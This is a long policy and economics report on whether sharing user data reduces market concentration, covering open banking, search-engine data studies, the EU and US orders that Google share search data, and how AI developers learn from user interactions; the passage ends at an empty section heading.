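A duty to share data cannot explain these differences in uptake. Australian banks had to provide data free of charge, under a regulator that could penalise them, yet for years hardly any customers used the system. American banks had no such duty, but people wanted the apps enough to hand over their passwords. Some Australians also handed over their passwords, and FinTech Australia, an industry group, told the Productivity Commission that the CDR's privacy rules were one reason why companies kept using them to scrape data. The early CDR figures therefore understate how many Australians shared their data, and the CDR may have lost users to scraping, an older method that was less secure but easier to build on.

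The number of users is also weak evidence about concentration. Neither the Australian nor the Brazilian figures show whether the largest banks lost deposits or loans to other firms. In the United States, the apps became popular without a right to the data, and their developers now have to negotiate its price with banks that offer competing products. Plaid can bargain on behalf of thousands of apps, while a new aggregator would have far fewer customers and therefore less bargaining power with the same banks.

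## What more interaction data is worth to a search engine

Under open banking, a bank keeps what it has learned from its customers as a group. Economists have closely studied the value of this kind of learning in web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. Microsoft, which owns the rival engine Bing, has argued that a newcomer would struggle to get enough data to build a good search engine. Google says the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. Sharing Google's data would reduce its lead only if it made a rival's results noticeably better and enough people switched because of the improvement.

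### What queries and clicks teach a search engine

A search engine crawls the web, fetching pages and storing information about them in an index. It can't visit every page every day, so it uses records of what people search for and open to decide which pages to fetch and how often to return to them. When many people type "recieve" and then retype it as "receive", the engine learns a spelling correction. Clicks also improve ranking. If most people who enter a query skip the first result and open the third, the engine can move the third one up.

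Cliqz, a small German search engine, counted how often people who entered a given query clicked on each web address. It also used counts from similar queries, so clicks by people searching for "Lady Gaga hits" helped it answer "Lady Gaga best hits", as Klein and colleagues explain.

Even a small search engine soon collects enough clicks on a popular query such as "weather" to learn which page people want, but more data helps with rare queries. The US federal court that ruled against Google in August 2024 found that 13 months of Google's user data equal roughly 17 years of Bing's. Google therefore collects about 16 times as much in the same period (204 months divided by 13). If people search for the same things on both engines, a query that reaches Bing twice a year reaches Google about 30 times. Thirty clicks are usually enough to show which page people want, even if a few are accidents,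 as both of Bing's may be.

Rare queries make up a large share of searches, though the exact figure depends on how one counts. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* that 38.7% of Bing searches were for queries entered fewer than 100 times in a year. Klein and colleagues put the share at 74%, but they counted queries that a much smaller group of users entered about once a week. Some of those queries would be common at Google's scale.

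### How much the results improve

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate how much additional data improves its results. They sampled 43,991 queries that Bing had not received in the previous year and followed them for the next 12 months. They measured relevance by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

Comparing popular queries with rare ones would be misleading, because a popular query such as "facebook.com" is also easy to answer. Following the same query over time avoids this problem but creates another. People who look up a news event on the first day may click more than those who only want to check the date a month later. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in click-through rate that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. They fitted this curve:

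click-through rate = α + β × (n^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here *n* is the number of past searches for the query, α is a starting level that depends on how easy the query is, β is the value of data, and θ measures how quickly the benefit of more data shrinks. If θ is 0, every search adds the same amount, and as θ nears 1, the curve approaches a logarithm. The estimate of θ is 0.95, so the relationship is nearly logarithmic.

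Each doubling of Bing's data raises its overall click-through rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Bing would need 4.28 times as much data, or just over two doublings, to match Google's scale in American desktop search. Allcott and colleagues estimate that this would raise its click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If the true multiple is 16, as the court's comparison implies, Bing would need four doublings, and the same formula gives a rate of about 26%.

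Extra data helps most with rare queries. By the formula, 1,000 more searches add almost 5 percentage points for a query Bing has received once, but only about 0.1 for one it has received 10,000 times. Adding 1,000 searches to every query would therefore raise Bing's rate to 25.0%, slightly more than matching Google's scale would.

Earlier studies found gains of a similar size. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) followed queries that were new to two large search engines and that each went on to receive between 1,000 and 2,000 clicks in a year. Click-through rates rose by about 2 percentage points over the first 1,000 clicks. On the one engine where the researchers could check, about 98% of clicks went to pages it had already found, and this share did not change as the data accumulated. The improvement therefore came from better ordering of those pages rather than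 from new ones.

Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi studied Yahoo's search logs in *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023). Allcott and colleagues report that the study found the click-through rate rose by 3 to 5 points between the first search for a query and the 5,000th. Allcott and colleagues' own curve shows a rise of 6.1 points. According to Klein and colleagues, Schaefer and Sapi also found that Yahoo learned faster when it could follow individual users' behaviour. Anonymised data may therefore be worth less to a rival than the original records are to the leader.

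More data can also help a search engine recognise that a rare query means the same as a common one. Di He and colleagues grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by the pages people clicked on and found that the queries had only about a tenth as many distinct purposes. With more data, they could link more of the rare queries to common ones. This effect seems modest for Bing. When Allcott and colleagues allowed for learning from related queries, Bing's estimated gain from matching Google's scale rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

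How much a gain of two or three percentage points matters depends on the gap between competing engines. Di He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, studied two engines that each had click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries. In their example, if an entrant could reach 60% with standard technology, another 2 or 3 points would close 20% to 30% of the gap.

### A small search engine with less data

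Bing already has a great deal of data. Klein and colleagues tested what data were worth to Cliqz, which had far less. Cliqz had found a partial substitute for Google's data by collecting anonymised records from people who used its browser or a Firefox extension. These records covered their searches on any engine, including Google.

The researchers drew 5,000 queries from one week in April 2020, 1,000 from each of five popularity groups. Cliqz produced results for every query at 12 data levels, from 0.1% to 100% of its click counts, without changing its algorithm. Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated results for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated results from Cliqz at five of the data levels, and from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced them.

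The raters found Cliqz about as good as Google on popular queries, where Cliqz needed only a fifth of its data to do its best. Even for the most popular queries, only about 65% of the two engines' top five results overlapped. On rare queries, Google's ratings were only slightly lower than on popular ones, while Cliqz's were much lower. More data also reduced the share of rated queries for which Cliqz returned no results, from 51% with 1% of its data to 13% with 10% and 3% with all of it.

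The method may exaggerate how much rare queries gained. To simulate having less data, Cliqz multiplied each click count by the chosen percentage and rounded down. A page with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, but a page with one click lost it even at the 90% level. Deleting a random half of the data would have kept about half of those single clicks. Rare queries probably have many pages with a single click, so part of their improvement between the 50% and 100% levels may come from the rounding. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, including that an algorithm retrained on less data would have done even worse.

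The experiment also cannot show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had received Google's data. Cliqz had no chance to test this, because it announced two days after the experiment that it was closing.

### Borrowing the leader's suggestions

Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese technology company whose app had recently begun suggesting ways to complete a search query as users typed. The company paid a leading search engine for suggestions and mixed them with its own. For 108 days in 2021, it withheld the purchased suggestions from a randomly chosen half of more than 2.3 million users.

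Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often in relative terms, so a click-through rate of 20% would have fallen to about 19.1%. They used the ordinary search button 5.7% more and did not search less overall. The researchers estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%. By that estimate, losing the leader's suggestions reduced clicks on the top result by about 0.9%.

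The loss shrank from between 8% and 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% by the end, so a short experiment would have made the leader's suggestions look about twice as valuable. Lei and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to learning. Without the leader's suggestions, the company showed more of its own and collected more data on how users responded to them. The loss was smaller for queries that people had entered more often before, which supports this explanation.

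Help from a leader can therefore slow an entrant's own learning, though this depends on what the entrant receives. This company got finished suggestions and lacked the information to train its algorithm on them. An entrant that received the underlying queries and clicks could learn from them directly. The experiment also can't separate the value of the leader's data from the value of the software that turned it into suggestions.

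### Why Google's users stay

Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2024 to find out what keeps people on Google. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of participants used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to a control group or one of three other groups.

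People in the active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and then received instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing, so the effort of changing a setting was not what kept most of them on Google. Among Bing users given the same choice, 14% picked Google.

Members of the default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those who kept Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

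The third group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which they made the same active choice as the first group. At $10, 58% of Google users switched. When the payments ended, 33% of those who had switched chose to keep Bing. In an exit survey of people who kept it, 66% said Bing was better than they expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Many people in this group had weak preferences, since Bing got 31% of searches even when the payment was $1. But some strongly preferred Google, which kept about a quarter of searches even when the payment was $25.

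The researchers also tested how much people cared about relevance. For half of those who got the $10 offer, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results without their knowledge, so the worst links on each page came first. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and people gave Bing lower ratings. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, an estimate that is not statistically different from zero but is also consistent with a fall of as much as 9 points.

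### What would happen if Bing had Google's data

Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of how people choose between Google and Bing. For people whose browser comes with Google as the default, Bing's share is

share = (1 − φ) × S(perceived quality gap − switching cost)

where φ is the proportion of people who never reconsider their default, and S converts the difference between Bing's perceived quality and Google's into the proportion who would choose Bing. The researchers estimate that φ is 34% and that the switching cost is less than one cent. They then simulated several policies, allowing for the feedback from more users to more data and better results.

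| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Bing receives Google's data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Users of Google's Chrome browser must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Everyone knows both engines' quality and chooses freely | 75.7% | $5.92 |
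| The same, and Bing receives Google's data | 75.6% | $5.94 |

Data sharing alone changes almost nothing, partly because of an assumption in the model. Sharing raises Bing's true quality, but choices in the model depend on perceived quality, and people who have never used Bing are assumed not to learn that it has improved, so their choices cannot change.

The last two rows are a better test, because they show the results when everyone knows how good both engines are. Even then, sharing data lowers Google's market share by only 0.1 percentage points. The effect is 0.5 points if people care about relevance as much as the experiment's margin of error allows.

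A rough calculation also suggests a small effect. Reversing Bing's results cut clicks on the top result by 15 percentage points and Bing's share by 3.4. Matching Google's scale would raise clicks on the top result by an estimated 1.3 points, about a twelfth of that drop. If share changes in proportion to clicks, Bing's share would rise by about 0.3 points among people who had tried it, or by 0.8 at the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range.

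Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data sharing more speculative than their other findings. They estimated the value of data only from new queries and had to extrapolate to popular ones. They also did not model how Google might respond. It might, for example, change its design to protect its advantage, which would probably make sharing even less effective. Sharing could be more effective if people who noticed Bing's improvement told others.

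The experiment was also limited to desktop users, who were younger and more educated than American adults in general. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

### Small engines, rare queries and market shares

Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary but probably not sufficient for more competition in search. Allcott and colleagues find that sharing would hardly matter. Their evidence conflicts less than these conclusions suggest, because they studied different recipients of the data and different outcomes.

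Cliqz had much more to gain than Bing, because its data would have had to double many more times to match Google's. By Allcott and colleagues' formula, an engine that matched Bing in every other way but had only a thousandth of Google's desktop data would have a click-through rate of about 19.5%. Receiving Google's data would raise that rate to 24.8%, a gain of more than 5 percentage points and about four times Bing's. This calculation extrapolates the formula well beyond the engine it was based on, but the Cliqz ratings also suggest that small engines lose most from a lack of data.

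If more data no longer improves Bing's results for popular queries, as happened with Cliqz, the logarithmic estimate of 24.8% may be too high. Individual users' gains can also differ greatly from the average. Someone who mostly searches for well-known websites may notice no improvement, while someone who looks up obscure technical faults may find an answer that was missing before.

Better relevance does not guarantee a larger market share. Microsoft added a version of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but Google's share of the world market had barely changed by September 2024. Klein and colleagues suggest that this shows how hard it is for a better algorithm to make up for a lack of data. But Google's share would also have held steady if most of its users never tried the improved Bing, and those users would not have noticed better results from shared data either.

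Data sharing may help a small engine most when something else leads people to try it, because the leader's data would give it a better chance of keeping them. The paid trials helped Bing because it was better than many participants had expected. A trial of Cliqz in 2020 might have hurt Cliqz, because people would have seen how poor its results were on rare queries.

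## Orders that Google share search data with rivals

The European Commission and an American court have both ordered Google to give rivals some of the data it collects from searches. Google must share this data in bulk, without users having to request it, so the orders avoid the low uptake among users that weakened Article 20 of the GDPR. Few of the companies eligible to receive the data may take it, however, as happened in Europe.

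### A dataset with one buyer

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must first anonymise searchers' personal data. It opened a licensing programme on 6 March 2024, the day before the duty took effect.

PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, describes this programme in its account of the Commission's later decision. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It also withheld figures for results that very few people had seen. These rules removed 90% to 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches.

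The two figures differ so much because most unique queries are rare. Suppose people make 1,000 searches, of which 650 are for the same 20 popular queries and 350 are for queries that each appear only once. Dropping the one-off queries removes 35% of the searches but 95% of the 370 unique queries. The studies of Bing and Cliqz found that a small search engine gains most from extra data on rare queries, so Google was mostly selling the data its rivals needed least.

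Google charged between €1.50 and €9 per thousand queries, depending on the buyer's revenue, or between €1.6 million and €9.9 million for the full European dataset for one quarter. The free sample had 1,000 rows but only 58 different queries. The programme attracted one licensee, which had bought only a small sample by the time of the Commission's decision.

After two years of talks, the Commission opened specification proceedings in January 2026. In such proceedings, it sets out what a gatekeeper must do to comply, without ruling on whether the company has broken the law or imposing a fine. It adopted its decision on 16 July 2026.

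### Who qualifies and what they receive

Any company that offers web search in the EU can apply for Google's search data, including one whose AI chatbot searches the web, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and fall outside Article 6(11). The Commission replied that such a chatbot combines a language model that writes the answer with a search component that finds and ranks web pages for the model to use. Developers call this use of retrieved pages grounding. In the Commission's view, the search component does the same job as a conventional search engine.

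An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years in a row or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk.

A new company with €5 million could not qualify for the data. The Commission accepts that the thresholds will exclude some genuine entrants, and suggests that companies that receive the data might sell those entrants better search results. OpenAI easily has enough users, since it has declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU. An order meant to weaken Google's position in search could therefore also strengthen one of the largest AI companies.

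The Commission's starting point was that Google should share all the data it collects to improve its own search engine, except data it must remove to protect users.

| | Google's 2024 programme | The Commission's 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Quarterly totals | Individual search records in daily batches |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Searcher's location | Country | Usually a region of about 150,000 to 800,000 people |
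| Behaviour | Number of clicks | Also the order and length of visits, hovering and scrolling |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |
| Basis of the price | Google's estimate of market value | Google's extra costs plus a limited return |

Recipients will also learn where advertisements appeared and whether people clicked them, but not which pages the advertisements led to. The Commission illustrates why this matters with the search "odm", an abbreviation that could refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. If 70% of searchers click an advertisement for hockey results, 10% click an ordinary hockey link and 20% click an ordinary link about manufacturers, then 80% want hockey. A rival that saw only the clicks on ordinary links would conclude that twice as many people wanted manufacturers as hockey.

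The data must cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its results, and AI Mode, its conversational version of search. The Commission considers the Gemini chatbot another way to use Google Search, but it left the terms for sharing Gemini data to later talks, so for now rivals will not receive records of what people ask it.

### How the anonymisation works

Google must first delete anything that directly identifies the searcher, such as account names, IP addresses and device numbers. It also deletes the exact time of the search but keeps the date. It then supplies the records in random order, so that one person's searches do not appear together.

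The next step removes rare terms. Software looks for names, street addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and similar items, and treats each one as a single term. Every other word is its own term. Google may share a query only if more than 50 signed-in users in Europe have searched for each of its terms over 13 months. It must also drop queries over a length limit, which it sets so that 95% of unique queries in each language fall below it.

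Under these rules, the query "knee pain after cycling Ghent" would stay in the shared data even if only one person had ever typed it, because every word is common. Google's 2024 programme would have deleted it. The rules would almost certainly remove a query containing a private person's full name and home address. PPC Land reports that the rule on rare terms removes between 10% and 20% of unique queries.

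Google then has to make sure that each searcher is in a large enough group. Every day it counts the signed-in users who searched in the same language, in the same region and on the same type of device. If there are fewer than 1,000, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the records. For example, if only 400 people around Ghent searched in Polish on a tablet that day, their records would give their location as Belgium. The European Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

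Finally, Google links as many as three queries when one clearly follows from another, as when someone types "jaguar" and then "jaguar habitat". This helps a rival work out what people meant, but three queries are too few to reveal much about a person's other interests.

The Commission accepts that some risk of identification remains after these steps, and relies on contracts to reduce it further. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, where they may not combine the data with other records or try to identify anyone. They must delete the data after 13 months. An independent auditor must approve a company's safeguards before the company receives any data, then check them again within six months and every year after that.

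### A ban on training general-purpose AI

Recipients may use the data only to improve search. An AI company can use the data to help its chatbot find better web pages to base its answers on, but not to train general-purpose AI models, including the language model that writes those answers.

A chatbot developer could use Google's data to build software that picks the right local page when someone asks which pharmacies in Leuven are open tonight. The developer could not use the data to make the chatbot's model better at reasoning or writing. Before releasing a ranking or retrieval model trained on the data, the developer must check that the model does not reproduce searches in a way that could expose the people who made them.

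This greatly limits how much the order can reduce concentration in AI. The order may narrow Google's lead in finding current information, but it gives rivals no data on how people react to an assistant's code, advice or drafts. The distinction may also be hard to enforce, because developers increasingly train one model both to search and to answer. An auditor can more easily verify where the data are stored than which of a company's later improvements came from them.

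Recipients also may not use the data for advertising or to systematically copy Google's results. The seven-day delay and the five-year limit are also meant to push them to develop their own search technology. Each company's five years start on the day it first gets access, so Google's duty continues for as long as the Commission designates its search engine under the Act.

### Cost-based prices

Google wanted to charge what the data were worth, but the Commission limited the price to the extra cost of preparing, storing and delivering them, plus a return no higher than Google's cost of capital. Google cannot charge for the original collection of the data, because its own search business already pays for that. It may add a margin for very large companies and in a few other exceptional circumstances, but never for small and medium-sized companies.

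Cost-based prices can still be high. Each recipient pays an equal share of the common set-up costs, based on how many companies Google expects to take part at the start. If those costs came to €12 million, each recipient would pay €1 million if Google expected 12 companies and €4 million if it expected three. A small search engine would pay the same share as a much larger one, whereas Google's 2024 prices rose with the buyer's revenue. Recipients also have to pay for audits and secure storage. Google must set the final price by January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether small companies can afford it.

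### Google's privacy objections

Google says these protections are too weak. Its senior director of competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decision would force the company to share private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). Another executive, Nick Fox, said people ask a search engine things they would not ask a spouse or a doctor, and warned that hackers could steal the queries once they left Google's data centres. The company also objects that users would not know about the sharing and would not have consented to it (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

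Google's central legal argument is that data count as anonymous only if identifying people from them is already practically impossible when the data leave the company. On this view, a contract cannot make up for weak anonymisation. The Commission argues that technical changes can lower the risk of identification, and that contracts and audits can then make it insignificant.

In April 2026 Google told journalists that its security team had linked searches in the proposed dataset to named people in less than two hours, in some cases revealing details such as a pregnancy. According to PPC Land, the Commission answered that the full exercise had taken at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers as well as outside experts. The Commission also said that Google had picked worst cases and tested them without the security controls that recipients must have. Google had also based its test on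 the April draft, which set the minimum group size at 50, and the Commission later raised this to 1,000.

The Commission's experts tested whether someone could link separate searches by the same person. Such links made it possible to identify users in search logs that AOL released in 2006. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but the number still tied together everything that person had searched for, such as a surname and a local landscaper. In the experts' tests on groups of 1,000 queries, attempts to link searches on similar topics succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and attempts to link unrelated searches did little better than guessing. Very similar searches were easier to link, with a success rate of about 50% in groups of 5,000. The experts' report had wrongly given that figure as 20%, and Google spotted the mistake.

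These tests suggest that a recipient could not rebuild many people's search histories. They are weaker evidence that a single query could not identify someone. A query that combines a job, a village and an illness may point to only one person, even though thousands of people use each word. The Commission replies that its other steps also protect such people. Google's objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Recipients hold search logs of their own, often from the same people, and Google argues that nobody could reliably detect a company that secretly compared the two sets of data. A yearly audit would probably deter an established business, but it might not catch a dishonest employee.

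Google has a commercial interest in these objections. During the public consultation, it contacted more than 60 outside parties, including academics and industry associations, and confirmed to the Commission that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the draft and called it a useful model for other jurisdictions.

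### The American remedy

The American order is a remedy for illegal conduct. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington found that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly through exclusive deals with browser developers, phone makers and mobile operators. The deals made Google the default search engine on the browsers and phones where people made about half of all American searches, so Google received the data from those searches. In September 2025, in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) ordered Google to give rivals some of the search data it had gained.

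Mehta based the order on how much more search data Google collects than its rivals. In one week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. He expected data sharing to help smaller search engines most, with diminishing returns after a certain point.

Google must share two sets of user data with "qualified competitors", companies that the government plaintiffs certify. One is the data behind Glue, a very large log that records queries, the results Google showed and how people interacted with them, including clicks and hovers. The other is the data used to train RankEmbed, an AI system that helps Google find relevant pages even when they lack some of the words in a query. RankEmbed learns from search logs and from scores that human raters give to results. Google must share the log data but can keep the scores, the trained system and its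 algorithms.

Qualified competitors will also get a single snapshot of information about Google's index, such as page addresses, when Google last visited each page and a spam score. They still have to fetch the pages themselves. Google must charge no more than its marginal cost for all these data. It must also sell rivals finished search results for five years on ordinary commercial terms, though rivals can use them for no more than 40% of their queries in the first year. Mehta did not require Google to sell its Chrome browser or to stop paying for default placement.

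### Why the court excluded Gemini's training data

The plaintiffs also wanted the user data that Google uses to train the AI models in its search engine and in products such as Gemini. Mehta refused. He found little evidence that Google used interaction data to train them, and no evidence that such data made its AI answers better than those of competitors. Google had considered using search clicks and queries in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but had decided that the benefit did not justify doing so.

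The market also looked competitive. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 it had about 85% of American use of AI chatbots, compared with 7% for Gemini. Google was well behind despite having far more search data, which suggests that a lead in search data doesn't automatically become a lead in AI assistants. Search data could still be useful to an AI developer, since people may have chosen ChatGPT because it came first.

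The following year, the Commission found that Google's chatbots are better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant at finding web content because of data from Google Search, according to PPC Land. This does not necessarily contradict Mehta's finding, because he considered the overall quality of chatbots' answers, including their factual accuracy, while the Commission considered only how well they search the web.

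Mehta's refusal also depended on the evidence from a single trial about Google. Google trains versions of Gemini further for use in search, and Mehta acknowledged that this training might use some search data. He did not decide how much a developer can learn from conversations with its own assistant, because the case was about search.

### Two transfers or a daily supply

Google has to give each qualified competitor the Glue and RankEmbed data at least twice. The plaintiffs had sought regular transfers for up to ten years. Mehta required more than one transfer because he agreed that rivals need fresh training data, but he did not think the violation justified a continuing supply.

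The main criticism of so few transfers is that some of what a search engine learns soon becomes outdated. A log from 2026 can improve a rival's spelling corrections for years, but it cannot show which page people want when they look up a phone released in 2028. Under the European decision, a company that stays for five years could receive about 1,800 daily batches. The American data could still give a small search engine a strong start, but the company will fall behind again on new topics unless it attracts enough users.

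Google's main economic objection was that sharing would discourage innovation. Its expert, the economist Kevin Murphy, said Google would invest less in search if rivals shared the returns. Suppose an improvement costs $100 million and would earn Google $150 million without sharing. Google would still make the improvement if sharing reduced those earnings by a fifth, to $120 million, but not if it halved them to $75 million. Sharing would therefore mainly stop projects that would otherwise have been barely profitable.

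The plaintiffs' expert, Dr Chipty, replied that better rivals would force Google to keep improving, and that those rivals would still invest to make their products different. Mehta mostly agreed. He added that search advertising earns Google too much for it to neglect search, and that competition in AI would keep it investing. He also limited the order to raw user data, so Google could keep the results of its engineering. Neither expert's prediction has been tested, and economic models also give conflicting results. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, both firms innovate more slowly once a market has tipped to one of them, which supports Chipty's argument.

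Brave, a small American company with its own search index, warned that if Google had to sell finished results at marginal cost, new companies would simply put their own brand on them. Mehta agreed and required commercial prices for results, but kept the price of the data at marginal cost.

### Where both orders stand

In early December 2026 both orders were still in force, and Google was challenging them in court. In Europe, Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It had to publish the application process by the end of August, provide draft contracts and test samples by September, and finish the anonymised dataset by November. Schwartz reported that applications were open by late September.

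On 29 September Google announced that it had appealed to the EU's General Court. It also asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). No ruling on that request had become public by early December, and the January deadline stands unless the court grants the request. A company that fails to comply with the Digital Markets Act risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

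In the United States, Google filed notice of its appeal in January 2026, and the government and states appealed too. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government and states want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google argues it won its position through legitimate competition. If Google wins, the data-sharing order will lose its legal basis.

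Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They were still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies. Google said there that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

No rival appears to have received data under either the July decision or the American judgment, so neither order can have changed search quality or market shares through shared data. In Europe, the number of companies that pass the audit and pay for access in 2027 will be the first sign of whether the new terms work. The Commission must evaluate the effects of its measures by July 2028.

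## How AI developers learn from their users

The court in the American case found little evidence that Google used interaction data to train Gemini, but other developers have described how they learn from their users and how much they gain. The gains are easiest to see in tools that suggest code, where a programmer either accepts or rejects each suggestion. People's reactions to a general chatbot are harder to interpret, and they probably helped make ChatGPT worse in April 2025.

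### From a conversation to a changed model

After pre-training, a developer trains the model further to give useful answers. Developers use interaction data mostly in this second stage, called post-training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process Meta used to improve a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Meta logs the conversations, then uses software to remove unsafe content and details that could identify someone, drop conversations that closely resemble others, and balance the rest. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample.

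The developer then looks for signs of whether each answer was good. Besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, Meta records whether users reply within ten minutes. Other developers analyse the reply itself. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to classify messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages refined or corrected an earlier request, and another 4.8% repeated one. Only 1.3% expressed praise or satisfaction.

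Developers can use such signals to train models in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers so that it produces similar ones. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

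People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Meta's uses a standard formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Meta also uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers to the same message, and fine-tunes on the answers it picks. Before a full release, Meta runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a random group of users and compares them for a week with users of the old one.

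### Whose conversations developers can use

OpenAI trains on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. It excludes conversations in Temporary Chat from training. It also does not train on data from its business products or its API by default, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, though business customers can choose to share data.

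Anthropic trains its models on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans if the user's settings allow it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates this policy to autumn 2025 and says the company keeps the data for five years. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that even when users refuse, the company may still use conversations that it flags for safety review and any that users send with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its business products have separate terms.

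Because of these policies, the number of users is a poor measure of how much a developer can learn. A company that buys ChatGPT for 5,000 employees adds revenue but, by default, no training data. When users leave, the developer also keeps what it has already learned from them. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off the model improvement setting stops future use of a user's data for training but does not affect models Anthropic has already trained.

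### Code suggestions that people accept or reject

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model using data on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

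In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance receives an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance receives an average of -0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

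The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would accept about 38% of those, or 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This is an improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it another training method could have achieved without user data.

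GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for Copilot, its competing assistant, had a 12% higher acceptance rate, and that users accepted and kept 20% more characters of suggested code. The second measure is useful because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion and then delete it.

Cursor's method needs fresh data. Once training has changed the model, old records no longer show how people would react to its suggestions. Cursor therefore releases an updated version and collects new reactions within two hours. Nie and colleagues at Meta also found that fresh data work better. They trained one copy of a chat model on recent conversations and another on conversations with earlier versions, and people engaged 10.6% more with the first. Shared data may therefore be worth less to a rival than to the leader, because they record reactions to the leader's model.

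### Coding agents that learn from live use

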